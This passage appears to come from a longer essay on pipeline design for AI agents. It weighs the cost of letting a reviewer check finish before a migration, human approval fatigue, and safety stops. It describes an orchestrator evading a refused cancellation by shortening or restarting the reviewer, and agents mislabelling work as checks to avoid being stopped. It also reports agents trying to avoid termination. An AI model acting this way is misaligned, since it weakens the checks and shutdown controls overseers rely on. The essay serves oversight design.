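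In general, let *d* be the share of migrations that are defective, *m* the share of defects that A and B both miss, *s* the share of those that C catches, and *H* the cost of a defect. The expected saving from letting C finish is

*s* · *H* · *dm* / (*dm* + 1 − *d*).

| Cost of a defect | Saving if C catches 90% | Saving if C catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $1,830 | $610 |
| $2,000 | $7 | $2 |

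Suppose letting C finish would cost another $25. Under Fareed's method of pricing time, $15 of that could come from an analyst who earns $100 an hour waiting nine minutes for the result. The other $10 could be for computing. The $25 excludes money already spent on C, because cancelling can't recover it.

Waiting for C is clearly worthwhile if a defect costs $500,000 and clearly wasteful if it costs $2,000. The break-even point is about $6,800, or $20,500 if C catches only 30% of what A and B miss. The lower rate is realistic if C tends to miss the same defects as A and B, but even then $500,000 is far above the break-even point.

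Other errors in the assumptions don't change that conclusion much. If only 0.2% of migrations were defective, C would still save about $180 when a defect costs $500,000. False alarms matter more in the cheap case. If C wrongly objected to 5% of sound migrations, and an engineer paid $100 an hour took an hour to dismiss each objection, the false alarms would cost about $5 per migration, which is most of the $7.

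The formula also works in reverse. Fareed proposes calculating the value of time implied by an operator's past choices and comparing it with the value the operator claims to hold. Similarly, a shop that routinely cancels C to save $25 is acting as though a defective migration costs less than $6,800, which may be lower than the owner's own estimate.

### Letting a random share of cancelled checks finish

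To use this formula, a team has to know how often C would have flagged a problem. It can estimate this by letting a random sample of the cancelled checks run to the end, much as Google sends shadow requests to slow servers.

Suppose the company selects 2,000 checks a month for cancellation but lets 5% of them finish, which gives 100 results. If there are no objections among the 100, the true rate of objections may still be above zero. With a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no objections is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. At 3%, the 1,900 checks it cancelled could still have produced as many as 57 objections.

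A month without objections is therefore weak reassurance. In the migration example, C objects to about one in 273 of the scripts that A and B approve, so a sample of 100 such scripts would contain no objections about 69% of the time, even though each finished check was worth $1,830 on average.

The number of clean results needed to justify cancelling a check depends on the cost of a missed defect. If a missed defect costs $2,000, a $25 check pays for itself only if it finds a defect at least 1.25% of the time. About 240 clean results would make a higher rate unlikely, and at 100 checks a month the company would have those within three months. If a missed defect costs $500,000, the threshold falls to one in 20,000, and the company would need about 60,000 clean results, which would take 50 years. Sampling is therefore a realistic way to justify cancelling a check only when a missed defect costs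 relatively little.

A program other than the orchestrator should draw the sample at random, or the sample may contain only quick and harmless checks. The company should also report each kind of check separately, since 95 clean style reviews are no evidence about database replays. When a sampled check finds a problem, somebody has to find out whether it was right and, if so, repair the damage. Sampling is therefore suitable only for checks at the log level, and the pipeline should hold every migration rather than a random 5% of them.

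A company that has never cancelled checks can start more carefully by introducing cancellation in stages, as Fareed recommends for early starts. The stages are a replay of old records, a shadow stage, a small live trial and then continuous adjustment, with an automatic switch-off if conditions change. In the shadow stage, the pipeline would note which checks it would have cancelled but let all of them finish. After a month, the developer would know how many objections the rule would have lost.

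### The cost of waiting

Holds and logs would use up the time and money that cancellation was meant to save if they applied to every cancellation, but they don't have to. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 checks a month guard actions where a defect would cost $500,000, and the other 1,980 guard actions where it would cost $2,000. Suppose the chances of a defect are the same as in the migration example.

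| Policy | Cost of finishing checks | Expected saving | Net gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel every check | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Let every check finish | $50,000 | $51,100 | $1,100 |
| Finish only the 20 checks on expensive actions | $500 | $36,600 | $36,100 |
| The same, plus a 5% sample of the rest | $3,000 | $36,600 | $33,600 |

The last row ignores the few defects that the sampled checks would find. Most of the benefit of letting checks finish comes from 1% of them, and holding only that 1% delays just 20 actions by a few minutes each. Letting every check finish is barely worthwhile, so people who complain about slow pipelines have a good case.

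The numbers are invented, and real costs don't fall into two neat groups. A company may also misjudge which actions are expensive. If it overlooks one of the 20 expensive actions each month, it loses about $1,830 in expected savings, roughly the cost of finishing 73 more checks. It can therefore afford to hold many doubtful cases.

A delay can itself do harm, as when a check holds up an urgent security patch. The developer should include that harm in the cost of waiting. For such a patch, waiting might cost thousands of dollars instead of $25, so it might be better to go ahead and keep a full log.

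### Do people read what they approve?

Approval fatigue is a more serious objection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in an earlier report. Most of those requests are probably harmless.

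Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, which is part of a product it sells, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful, but they would have to refuse such commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the reviewer.

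The same data show that a person might add little as a second check. The automatic reviewer let 116 commands through, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A person's approval therefore can't replace C. If a person noticed a defective migration as often as the testers noticed a dangerous command, the person's review would be worth about $280, compared with $1,830 for C's. It is probably worth less, because the fault is inside a script that looks like routine cleanup.

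Asking a person for approval is a weak safeguard unless that person has the time and information to refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of mishaps with agents and files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let participants write their own rules, including rules that the agent must ask first. Under these rules, agents took 148 actions that went beyond their task, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

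The remedy is to ask for human approval rarely. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's coding agent stops for approval about 200 times less often when a separate agent reviews its risky actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concluded that screening by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and few interruptions, but that no product had adopted it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic reviewers now come close to this approach, though the companies that sell these reviewers published most of the results.

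Under the proposal, a person would have to decide even less often. Suppose again that 20 checks a month guard expensive actions, and that a reviewer gets stuck once in 50 runs. A person would then have to decide what to do about a stuck or objecting reviewer about once every two months, which is rare enough to spend half an hour on each request.

People also seem to review a substantial request more carefully than a single command. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject many plans because they want something different rather than because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading them. A request to drop C should therefore look more like a plan, and explain what C was examining and has found so far, how many customer records the migration will delete, and whether a backup could restore them. *Let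 the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether users could recover from an action, and that irreversible actions should require additional confirmation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the request should make clear what happens if nobody answers, and the agent should pause in that case.

An orchestrator may work around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents by design look for another route after a person denies a request, and one interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. An orchestrator that isn't allowed to cancel C might instead shorten C's time limit or restart it on a smaller copy of the data. The hold therefore has to apply to the migration itself, so that the orchestrator gains nothing from weakening C. The pipeline could also limit repeated attempts.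 In Claude Code's auto mode, if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the program goes back to asking the user.

### Labelling work as a check to avoid being stopped

If checks are harder to cancel than other work, an agent might label its own work a check to keep it from being cancelled. There seems to be no published case of this, but it isn't far-fetched, since some of Anthropic's agents tried to avoid being terminated by other agents on the same computer.

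The label would not help the agent much, because authorised people and the scheduler could still stop it. A check also has a time limit, like any other work. If a supposed reviewer reaches its limit without running a test or reading a file, the pipeline has no verdict and can start a different reviewer.

A bigger danger is that, if any agent could attach a check to any action, one agent could use false checks to hold up a rival's work forever. So only checks the developer listed before the run should be able to hold a step automatically, and each should specify the action and the version it examines.

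That rule will sometimes fail because the developer's list leaves out a check that would have mattered, so an agent that notices an unexpected danger still needs a way to report it. The pipeline could let any agent object, pause an irreversible step for a few minutes, and have a separate reviewer decide whether the objection includes verifiable evidence, such as a failing test. It would also have to limit how many pauses each agent can cause.

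### Safety stops need no approval

When a person orders a safety stop, the pipeline should carry it out at once, whatever the work and whatever its level, even if this stops a reviewer that has just objected. The pipeline can log the stop afterwards.

Microsoft has taken a similar position on AI systems in general. Constantin reports that Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model at any time, even in the middle of a task. The company's draft code of conduct would require its AI never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). It would also count any violation as a failure, so an agent that evaded a stop to finish its task would have failed. These are statements of intent from September and October 2026. When Microsoft published the draft, it planned six weeks of public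 comment before using the code to train its models.

Nadella's other principles include that no model should check its own work and that audits shouldn't depend on the model under review. These fit the proposal, which separates stopping a check from going ahead without it. A person who presses the stop key shouldn't have to explain whether reviewer C is dangerous or just slow, because explaining takes time and the person may not know yet. The pipeline stops C either way but keeps holding the migration, so someone who is only impatient can't get the migration through by claiming a safety concern.
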